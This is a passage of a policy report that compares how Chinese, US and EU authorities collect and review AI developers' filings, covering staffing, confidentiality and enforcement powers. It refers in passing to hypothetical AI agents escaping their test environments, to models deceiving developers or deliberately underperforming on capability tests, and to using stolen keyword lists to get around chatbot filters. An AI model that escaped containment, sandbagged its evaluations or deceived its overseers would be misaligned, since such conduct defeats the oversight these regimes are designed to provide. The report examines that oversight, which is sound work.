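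These are all completed filings, so they do not show how many companies are waiting, how many gave up, or how often testers sent a model back. A rise in filings could mean that officials are working faster, that they are asking fewer questions, or that more companies are applying. A model's absence from the registry also proves little. Bit Wise cites a May 2024 estimate by the technology outlet 36kr that only about 45% of 305 Chinese models had completed a filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned to launch them.

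Figures on waiting times would be more informative. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If every province took that long, roughly 130 filings would have been under way at any time in autumn 2026, which a national agency could manage. But the officials were presenting the city's progress in the digital economy, and their average may leave out the months companies spend preparing documents.

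The CAC's notice also records only one change to an existing filing in September and October, although AI companies update their models often. Companies do file again for some changes. In November, 第一财经 reported that Apple had completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops. Under the standard, a company should repeat its own safety assessment after an important update to a model. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at the CAC then looks at the new version, so a filing may describe an older version than the one people are using.

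### Who does the technical reading

Provincial offices receive the applications, and Beijing's handles an especially large number. The city had more than 200 filed models by January 2026, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC outsources the model tests to third-party agencies, but Bit Wise could not identify them.

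An undated Shanghai tender for security assessments of new internet technologies, *互联网新技术新应用安全评估专项*, sets out the work a contractor would do for the city's cyberspace office. The contractor would carry out at least 28 assessments, covering online news services, popular apps and generative AI. It would also supply tools for testing models and monitor services already online. It would provide at least 12 person-months of on-site work to advise companies by phone and help them fill in their filing documents.

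In another tender, 上海市徐汇区新型工业化推进办公室's *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务* (2025), the industrial development office of Shanghai's Xuhui district offered up to 1.25 million yuan for a contractor to coach local companies through filing and test their algorithms regularly. The district wanted every company that should file to do so. Coaching probably makes the documents more complete, but officials learn less from a report polished by a consultant about how well the company understands its own model.

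State-linked institutes and AI companies both helped write the test. The 41 organisations that drafted the 2025 standard include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, which also runs the CAC's website. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek took part too. These companies know things about models that officials may not, but they have an interest in a test they can pass.

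The CAC may not have had the capacity to review every filing thoroughly. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering a thorough review only for high-risk models. The agency had already relaxed its checks on data exports in spring 2024, partly because it could not keep up with applications. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process for large models" and reduce companies' costs. The rapid growth of application registration, which keeps simpler products out of the full procedure, is consistent with that promise.

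Content testing is fairly easy to outsource because it takes many hours but few rare skills. If testers repeated all the standard's hand checks, they would read 1,600 answers per model, which would take about 53 hours per round at two minutes an answer. By the earlier backlog calculation, about 30 people could handle the whole country's filings at the pace of autumn 2026. A contractor could train 30 people to spot forbidden content far more easily than it could find 30 who can read an agent's logs and explain why it broke out of a test environment.

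Outsourcing also increases the number of people who see a company's documents. Leaking the attachments Bit Wise lists would be less dangerous than leaking the description of weight security that the US Commerce Department asked for. A stolen keyword list would help someone get around a chatbot's filters, but not steal the model. The test accounts are more sensitive because they let outsiders use a model before its release.

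### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

The current standard does not require companies to test whether their models could escape human control or help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Its predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), came from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, in February 2024. It told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. That clause set no test or pass mark, and the 2025 standard omits it.

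Some dangerous answers could still fall under the broader headings. A recipe for a nerve agent, for example, might count as endangering national security or someone's health. But a tester who has learned to recognise forbidden opinions cannot judge whether the recipe would work, and it would count in the score as one bad answer among a thousand.

The standard does cover some technical security. Companies must audit the software they build on, keep the training environment separate from the live service, and check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. An assessor verifies the audits and backdoor checks by reviewing the company's records, so the result depends on how honestly and completely the company keeps them.

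Loss of control may also happen before a company has anything to file. The standard covers services offered to the public, not models used only in-house. Bit Wise heard that officials interpret "public-facing" broadly and may include some products for businesses, but even that reading covers only products. If the hypothetical Larkfield agent had escaped from an internal test in Shanghai, the CAC would not have learned of the model through the generative AI filing process.

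The 2026 changes extended regulation to new kinds of product more than to new kinds of danger. According to GMT8 Press' *Personified interactive service providers are not allowed to provide user interaction data* (2026), the CAC and four other departments issued measures in April on AI services that imitate human interaction, with security duties running from deployment to shutdown. The measures took effect in July, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm 植德律师事务所 (Merits & Tree). The CAC completed one filing for such a service in September and October. The same digest reports that China's main planning agency wants to speed up work on an AI law. A general law could cover models that companies never release, if its drafters chose to include them.

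### Regulatory knowledge or content control

Sheehan calls the registry a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance because officials keep reusing it in later rules. Bit Wise suggests that control over which models go online could become a stronger tool for governing future frontier risks. The best argument for this view is how much the procedure has changed. In 2022 the CAC collected forms after launch. By 2024 testers were questioning models before launch, often more than once. The 2025 standard set out what an assessor should examine for each requirement and what result to expect. If the government decided to test whether models could help with weapons, it would already have access to unreleased models, and companies would already be used to fixing the problems testers find.

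The opposing view is that the registry mainly serves to control content. *Digital Rights Report July 2026*, from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, argues that political requirements increasingly shape the design and operation of AI systems in the country. The registry's origins and the test's composition both support this view.

During 2026 the Ministry of Public Security, which is separate from the internet regulator, had police inspect AI models and services that had already completed a filing or registration. Its cybersecurity bureau described the results on 6 December, as the newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau said most operators were still concentrating on making their models say fewer wrong things and lacked verifiable control over how people used the models' output and data. This is consistent with companies preparing mainly for the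 test they had to pass. The bureau also complained that companies bought security equipment they never used and announced rules they did not follow. It reminded them that a filing is an entry procedure and not proof of safety.

The registry also seems to miss much of the market. By July 2026, the first stage of a CAC campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所. By the end of June, the CAC and its local offices had completed fewer than 1,600 filings and application registrations combined. Unless the campaign counted many versions of the same service, most of those products cannot have been filed or registered.

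The two views are compatible. Running censorship tests has taught officials how to get early access to a model, divide the work among contractors and make a company fix what they find, but they have had much less practice at judging dangerous capabilities. To use the registry against catastrophic risks, the CAC would need testers who can tell a workable weapon recipe from a merely plausible one, and a rule that covers powerful models before anyone plans to release them.

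## The US Commerce Department's AI survey, 2023 to 2026

The US Commerce Department set out to learn about dangers that China's registry mostly leaves out, such as models that help people make biological weapons or copy themselves to other computers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could legally force developers to answer questions, but it had little power to act on a worrying answer. BIS sent a single survey, in January 2024, and then proposed quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order behind both in January 2025, before the quarterly reports began.

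### Why an export-control agency got the job

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Secretary to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks include making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

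The White House used the Defense Production Act of 1950 as the order's legal basis. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) predicted that the duty would apply to companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated that power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

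BIS is best known for export licences, but it also surveys industries on behalf of the armed services, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA. Those surveys mostly cover employment, suppliers, finances and research. BIS therefore already had the legal authority, a survey programme and confidentiality rules, and it sent out its AI survey 88 days after Biden signed the order, much sooner than a new agency would have.

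The choice of law also meant that BIS had to present AI reporting as a study of the defence industry. The uses of the information listed in the proposed rule in the Federal Register therefore include deciding whether to stimulate the development of dual-use models. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out that the reporting section drew on a Cold War defence law, although concerns about broader harms, such as discrimination and lost jobs, had driven the order. That mismatch matters less for questions about weapons and cyberattacks, which concern national defence.

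### What BIS learned from the first survey

BIS sent the survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use models. That month, the White House said the reporting had begun, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*. By September, major AI developers and computing providers had answered, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

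The answers are confidential, and nothing public shows how closely BIS staff analysed them. The best clues are in the rule BIS proposed that September. BIS estimated there that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the reporting thresholds, a range it could reasonably have guessed without any survey. It also stated that all or virtually all models in use were below the computing threshold, citing a public blog post by the research group Epoch AI.

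BIS may have known more than it wrote. A precise count could have revealed something about a particular company's plans, and a public source is safer to cite than a confidential answer. The proposal also excused companies that had already submitted "complete information" from reporting it again, so somebody at BIS presumably checked the answers for gaps or planned to, though a clerk can do that without understanding a red-team result.

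The AI Safety Institute, a group of specialists elsewhere in the Commerce Department, was the obvious place for BIS to seek help. NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, announced that one of the institute's purposes was to support the department's duties under Biden's order. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, was the institute's head of AI safety. But the proposed rule does not mention the institute, and there is no public evidence that BIS showed it the survey answers.

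### The quarterly reports

The proposed rule would have turned the one-time survey into a regular exchange. A company would have had to notify BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The same requirement would have applied to acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations a second and network connections faster than 300 gigabits a second. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a threshold of 10^23 operations.

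The two main thresholds fit together. If *C* is the number of operations in a training run, *R* is the cluster's theoretical maximum speed and *u* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, the run takes a time of

*t* = *C* / (*uR*)

With *u* at 40%, a cluster at the cluster threshold would take 10^26 / (0.4 × 10^20) seconds, or about 29 days, to complete a run at the run threshold. The rule would therefore have covered clusters that could complete a reportable run in about a month or less.

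After a notification, BIS would have sent detailed questions about the training plans, the security of the model weights, red-team results and other risks to national security.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notify BIS of activities and plans | Company | 15 January, April, July and October |
| Send detailed questions | BIS | None |
| Answer the questions | Company | 30 days |
| Point out missing information | BIS | None |
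| Supply the missing information | Company | 14 days |
| Ask for clarification | BIS | None |
| Clarify | Company | 7 days, with extensions on request |

The rule set deadlines for the companies but none for BIS, so BIS could have taken six months to ask its first question. The Department of Homeland Security similarly took years to review chemical plants' security plans.

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from the Californian case, planned in March to start a large training run in August. It would have told BIS by 15 April. If BIS had sent its questions on 1 May, Larkfield would have answered by the end of the month, and BIS could have learned how the company protected its training systems before the run began. But if Larkfield had decided on 16 April to start training in May, its next notification would not have been due until 15 July, by which time the run could have finished.

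The schedule was even less suited to emergencies, because the rule did not require companies to report incidents when they happened. If one of Larkfield's agents had escaped its test environment in late April, BIS might have learned of it only from the company's answer to a later question about risks.

BIS estimated that the companies would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. For 15 companies, that is about 83 hours each per quarter, or roughly two weeks' work for one person, so BIS apparently expected fairly short answers. It did not estimate how long its own staff would need to read them. Fifteen companies answering every quarter would have produced an average of five sets of answers a month, as many filings as in the earlier example of ten developers. BIS would therefore have needed between two analysts and about 13 specialists, depending on how deeply they checked each set.

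### Who would have read the answers

BIS was growing before the survey, but mainly to do other work. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), its funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, and its funding roughly doubled, growing by $97 million. Congress provided about 60% of that increase in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS used that money primarily to strengthen export controls after Russia invaded Ukraine and to set up an office for the security of the technology supply chain.

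These figures do not show how many employees understood frontier AI. The bureau had engineers who evaluated exports of advanced chips, and some of them could probably have checked a company's description of its computing cluster. It takes different experience to judge whether a test of a model's biological-weapons capabilities was hard enough, or whether the model deliberately underperformed on it.

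BIS also lacked a plan for acquiring such people. GAO found that BIS had last done bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016 and had since planned its staffing one budget year at a time. A new task that needs perhaps a dozen rare specialists is easy to overlook in that process, especially when thousands of exporters are waiting for licences. BIS processed nearly 38,000 licence applications in fiscal 2023. It also faces more outside pressure over licences than over the survey, because exporters will complain to Congress about late shipments and AI developers have no reason to complain if their answers go unread.

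### Storing and sharing the answers

As written, the Defense Production Act gives survey answers strong protection. It forbids the government from publishing or disclosing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. A developer could therefore describe its security weaknesses with less fear that a competitor would obtain its answers through a public records request.

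In the proposed rule, BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. By then it had already collected the first survey answers. More than seven months after sending out the survey, BIS had still not settled on a design for a larger, permanent system. It may have wanted advice on that system, so its question is not evidence that it was storing the existing answers carelessly.

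Companies would have emailed their quarterly notifications to an ordinary government address, and BIS would have given separate instructions for submitting the detailed answers. Even a short notification could have revealed to a competitor or a foreign government that a company planned a very large training run within six months.

Strict confidentiality can also keep information from people who need it. BIS runs surveys for other federal bodies, so it can evidently share results within the federal government. Sharing an alarming answer with a foreign government or a state health department would have been harder, and might have required a decision by the president.

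BIS has had trouble sharing information even with the agencies that routinely help it review export licences. GAO found that BIS did not give the Departments of Defense, Energy and State ready access to all the relevant information, which was spread across several classified and unclassified systems. If BIS had stored the AI survey answers in a similar way, a biologist at the Department of Energy might have struggled to see a red-team result that required biological expertise.

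### What BIS could do about an alarming answer

Suppose Larkfield had told BIS that its unreleased model gave testers accurate advice on making a pathogen more infectious. BIS could have asked for clarification within a week. If the company had been evasive, the Act would also have allowed the government to subpoena records, inspect the premises and take sworn testimony. These investigative powers are much stronger than those of California's emergency office. They might also have let officials examine the model, if a court had accepted that the model counted as company "property" open to inspection.

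The proposed rule did not let BIS order Larkfield to stop training, add safeguards or delay the release. BIS said the information would help the government decide whether to invest in the defence industry, counteract dangerous capabilities or ensure that companies had adequate protection against theft and misuse. It did not say how it would make a company improve that protection. Export controls, the bureau's main tool, keep goods and technology from reaching the wrong foreign buyers, so they would do little about a dangerous model running in an American data centre.

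BIS would probably have had to take the problem to the White House or ask the AI Safety Institute to test the model. NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. But those agreements did not cover every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If Larkfield had not signed one, the department's specialists would have depended on the company's goodwill or BIS's legal powers.

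Commerce therefore had most of what it needed to investigate a model, but it was split between BIS, which could compel answers, and the institute, which had people who could interpret them. A written procedure for sharing survey answers and requesting joint tests could have connected the two with little effort. But neither could have ordered a company to fix any problems they found.

The federal government can sometimes stop a model even when the agency that receives a filing has no power to do so. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities at a time when no reporting duty was in force. A filing can therefore lead to action if it reaches someone senior enough, but this is less dependable than a law that specifies who must decide, on what grounds and how quickly.

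### BIS after the order's revocation

Comments on the proposed rule were due by 11 October 2024. BIS then had 101 days to consider them and publish a final rule before Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order that day, and BIS never published a final rule.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect the information but did not change the Defense Production Act, so the Act's confidentiality rule should still protect the answers from the first survey. BIS has not said publicly whether it kept them, deleted them or gave them to another agency. Even if it still has them, they describe companies' plans and safeguards from early 2024, several generations of models ago.

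BIS soon had trouble with its ordinary work of licensing exports. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) describes a policy review that led to a pause in licensing while several senior career employees left. Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025) reports that thousands of licence applications were stalled by August 2025, and that two sources described the agency as nearly paralysed.

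TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story from April 2026, gives the most detailed account of the staff losses. BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, or 19%, which implies about 430 remained. Those who left included engineers and at least 15 licensing officers. Nearly a fifth of the 218 people in Export Administration had left. That unit, whose head had signed the proposed AI rule, had no permanent head by 2026.

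In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the average licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, about 20% below its average for 2019 to 2023. Staff losses explain only part of the slowdown. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications had also reduced the number processed. Several others said that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. If so, BIS had a bottleneck like the single quality reviewer in the chemical security programme.

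The bureau also took on more work, including the investigations behind Trump's tariffs on particular industries. These investigations probably compete for the industry analysts who would have handled an AI survey. BIS received a 23% budget increase for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for export enforcement. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes signs that the bureau was about to issue more rules again. BIS had still not produced the workforce plan that GAO recommended, and the Commerce Department told GAO in May 2026 that it had nothing new to report.

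If the AI rule had survived, its quarterly reports would have gone to an agency that was losing technical staff and falling behind on licences. A team protected from reassignment could have kept up, with only five sets of answers a month to read. Without that protection, officials could easily have moved the AI analysts to the licensing backlog.

### Where developers send information now

As of December 2026, no federal body receives regular filings from frontier AI developers under a legal duty. Companies share information and models by agreement, mainly with the successor to the AI Safety Institute and with national security agencies. Bills before Congress would make some testing compulsory.

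The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised to keep addressing safety while giving more weight to innovation. In 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.

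Access to a model can be more useful than a written filing because testers can check the developer's claims themselves. But NIST's original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered major new models around the time of their public release. Testing under those agreements would not necessarily reveal that an experimental agent had escaped from a company's internal test, and a voluntary agreement gives the center no power to demand the agent's logs.

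The center is also small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. BIS's budget is roughly 20 times as large, judging by GAO's figures for 2024. The center has other duties, such as assessing Chinese models and representing the United States in international talks on AI standards.

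In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as the center's acting director. The center had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without that research, outsiders have lost one of the few ways to tell whether the center's staff are finding anything.

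In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes, while supporters think the center could gain influence and money. Both could happen. The center can't give orders, so it has much to gain from quick access to people who can, but its staff are more likely to record unwelcome results if they are independent.

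National security agencies have also become more important recipients. Executive Order 14409, signed by Trump on 2 June 2026, asks developers to let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads work on the classified tests of hacking ability used to decide which models are powerful enough to qualify. The Treasury leads work on a framework for companies to disclose their models, with NIST among several contributing agencies.

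The NSA has much more experience handling secrets than a small civilian center, and it employs people who understand cyberattacks. That should help it assess models that can break into computers. It is less clear that its staff could judge whether a model helps with biological weapons or deceives its developer, risks the order does not emphasise. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, and notes that the order relies on existing budgets.

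It is unclear how much information companies now provide. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finished the testing framework by its August deadline. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Later that month Trump asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but by early November his administration had not said how it would check whether they did.

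## Staffing the EU AI Office before it could compel answers, 2024 to August 2026

The European Union opened its AI Office in June 2024 and spent two years hiring before the office could force developers to answer questions. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, had legal powers before it had a known team to interpret developers' answers. When the AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, about 70 people worked in the two units that supervise frontier AI. Several had worked at leading AI organisations, but the units were much smaller than outside observers had recommended.

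### The office and its supervisory units

National authorities enforce most of the EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024. According to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), only the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It does so through the AI Office, which is part of its digital department.

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, most of which promote AI or coordinate policy. Two matter for filings. The AI Safety unit studies the dangers of the most capable models and how to test for them. The Regulation and Compliance unit contributes to investigations and sanctions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office's total headcount therefore includes many people who would never read a developer's filing.

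The Commission quickly chose most of the office's managers, several of them from its own ranks, but the technical posts took longer to fill. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (June 2024) reported that the office still lacked a head of the safety unit and a chief scientific adviser. Both posts were still open in autumn 2025, after developers' duties had begun, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

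### A year of duties without penalties

Since 2 August 2025, a company that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the EU's legal category for the most capable models, the company must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Companies have until August 2027 to meet these requirements for models released before August 2025.

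The law presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold BIS proposed, so the EU's rules reach more models. According to a guide to the Act run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that the model will meet it.

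In the first year, the office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to Wilson Sonsini. If Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, sent a one-paragraph summary of its biological-weapons tests, an official could point out that it left out the questions and the scores. Larkfield could reply, without risking a fine, that it considered the summary adequate.

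Larkfield would still have had a reason to cooperate, because it knew the same officials could threaten a fine from August 2026. The dialogues also gave new staff a chance to learn how each company worked. The office has called such dialogues its preferred first tool and said they may intensify now that it has formal powers.

The Commission also said it would supervise companies that signed its voluntary code of practice mainly by checking whether they kept to it. This saves staff time because the code gives officials a detailed list of commitments to check. Companies that did not sign could expect more requests for information, Christoph notes. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But a company's willingness to cooperate is a poor guide to how dangerous its next model will be.

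### How many people the office had

Published staff figures are hard to compare because some are plans and others count current staff, and most cover the whole office. Euronews (2024) and Eunews (2024) reported the early plans. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, counted the staff implementing it separately. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported a later recruitment plan.

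The two most useful staffing figures date from 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave one in a reply to a parliamentary question, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives the other, a July count of staff in the two supervisory units.

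| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | About 100 | Planned staff, whole office | Euronews |
| May 2024 | 140 | Planned staff, whole office | Eunews |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Staff in post, about 30 of them implementing the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Staff in post, whole office | Transformer |
| November 2025 | 53 | Extra posts sought for centralised enforcement and a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI under supervision | Bertuzzi |
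| 2026, before August | More than 140 | Staff in post, more than 40 of them in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 71 | Staff in post in the safety and compliance units | Politis |
| During 2027 | About 40 | Extra posts expected in those two units | Politis |

The office took about two years to reach the size announced in May 2024, and only about half of its staff worked in the supervisory units. If the safety unit had just over 40 people, the compliance unit would have had about 30.

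Virkkunen was answering Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the Parliament, who had asked after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She replied that most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That means at least 21 of the 40. Cybersecurity experience would help them judge how well a company protects its model weights or how an agent broke into a server, but it would be less useful for judging whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work in a laboratory.

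Reports differ on when additional staff would arrive. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described 38 more people who would begin monitoring AI companies as enforcement started. Politis reported that about 40 posts would become available during 2027. The two figures probably refer to the same posts. Politis gives the more specific timetable, and if it is right, the office began enforcement with the 71 people it already had.

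Outside estimates of the staff needed are much higher. Voss wanted more than 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph cites that figure without explaining how Pour Demain calculated it.

By a rough estimate, the AI Office's 21 technical staff could evaluate about one in five major models. This assumes that a thorough evaluation takes ten specialists two months, or 2,400 hours at 120 hours a month each. The 21 staff work about 30,000 hours a year. If they spent half of that time on evaluations and the rest on documents and dialogues, they could evaluate six models a year. Ten developers that each released three major models a year would produce 30.

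With 160 staff, half of them technical, the office could evaluate 24 of the 30 models. On these invented but plausible numbers, Pour Demain's figure makes sense if the EU wants to test most major models itself, but would be excessive if the office mainly read documents and tested a model only when something looked wrong.

### Why hiring was hard

The office could not compete with AI companies on pay. Transformer found job advertisements offering between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, taxed at a low rate, while technical workers at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer a sought-after candidate more.

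Recruits also had to be EU citizens, which excluded most American, British, Indian and Chinese specialists, including those already living in Brussels. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said there were very few European AI specialists, and that many of them preferred to work in the United States or in cities such as London and Paris. There was also pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. Baneth thought this was an unwritten political wish rather than a formal rule, but it could still slow the choice between two candidates.

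The hiring procedure took several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some applicants took other jobs while they waited. The posts the Commission advertised in 2026 were contract posts, which may put off people with secure jobs elsewhere. If contract staff leave after a few years, the office also loses what they have learned about each developer.

The office still attracted some strong candidates. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two hiring rounds in 2024. The safety unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. Evidently, money was not the deciding factor for everyone, and a regulator with real powers can offer experience that a company cannot.

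### More money in London, more power in Brussels

The UK institute is the most natural comparison because it also employs specialists to examine frontier models for a government. In August 2025 it had around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. The AI Office had around 125 people at about that time, spread over all its tasks, and even in 2026 Virkkunen's answer guaranteed only about 21 technical people in its safety unit.

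The institute received £100 million ($135 million) in initial funding and the AI Office €46.5 million ($55 million), according to Center for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. The two sums may not cover the same period or kinds of work. Euronews reported that the Commission had planned the office without additional money in the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027.

The institute's hiring rules probably mattered as much as its budget. It can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two people moved from the AI Office to the institute in 2025.

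But Britain had no equivalent of the AI Act, so the institute depended on companies to let it test their models. If Larkfield refused, the institute's 90 technical staff could examine only what the public could use. The AI Office can now fine a company for refusing access. It would need fewer people than the institute to get access to a model, but its staff would need just as much skill to learn anything from it.

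Uuk also pointed out that the institute's staff could concentrate on advanced models without running a regulatory system. AI Office staff had to write guidance, help draft codes and answer companies' questions as well, so some of the 71 people in the supervisory units were doing work that had little to do with reading filings.

### Outside experts

Under the Act, the office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission selects and who can also advise national authorities. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It was therefore little help during most of the year in which the office was learning to read developers' documents.

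The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. At least a simple majority, 31 of the 60 members, must support an alert. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer on its behalf.

The deadline matters because a recipient can otherwise leave a warning unanswered, as the SEC's staff did with parts of the Madoff complaints. But it applies only to the decision, not to any investigation that follows. The panel may also be slow to reach a majority on a new and ambiguous danger, particularly if only five or six members specialise in it.

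Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems, became the office's lead scientific adviser in time for the start of enforcement. The job includes supporting model testing and evaluation. One adviser cannot carry out all the tests, so the office also planned to buy help. In July 2025 it opened a €9 million tender for technical support in assessing systemic risks, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*.

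Other EU bodies also contribute. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, published outside studies on how to judge a model's capabilities, reach and risks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission's digital department. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos.

For a formal evaluation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission appoint panel members directly, choose people from a standing list or hire a contractor. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This is sensible, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working for developers,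 and a strict ban would leave the Commission with evaluators who had never tested such a model.

Contractors cannot replace permanent staff entirely. Someone at the office has to decide what a contractor should test, notice if the test was too easy, and explain the result to the lawyers. Chinese officials can check a contractor's content tests by rereading the chatbot's answers. But an official without technical training would find it much harder to check an evaluator's conclusion that a model could not have escaped its test environment.

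### Keeping developers' information secret

The confidentiality duty in Article 78 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Houthoff's *AI Act* (2025). It therefore covered the year in which developers sent information without facing fines. The July 2026 regulation sets out more detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine.

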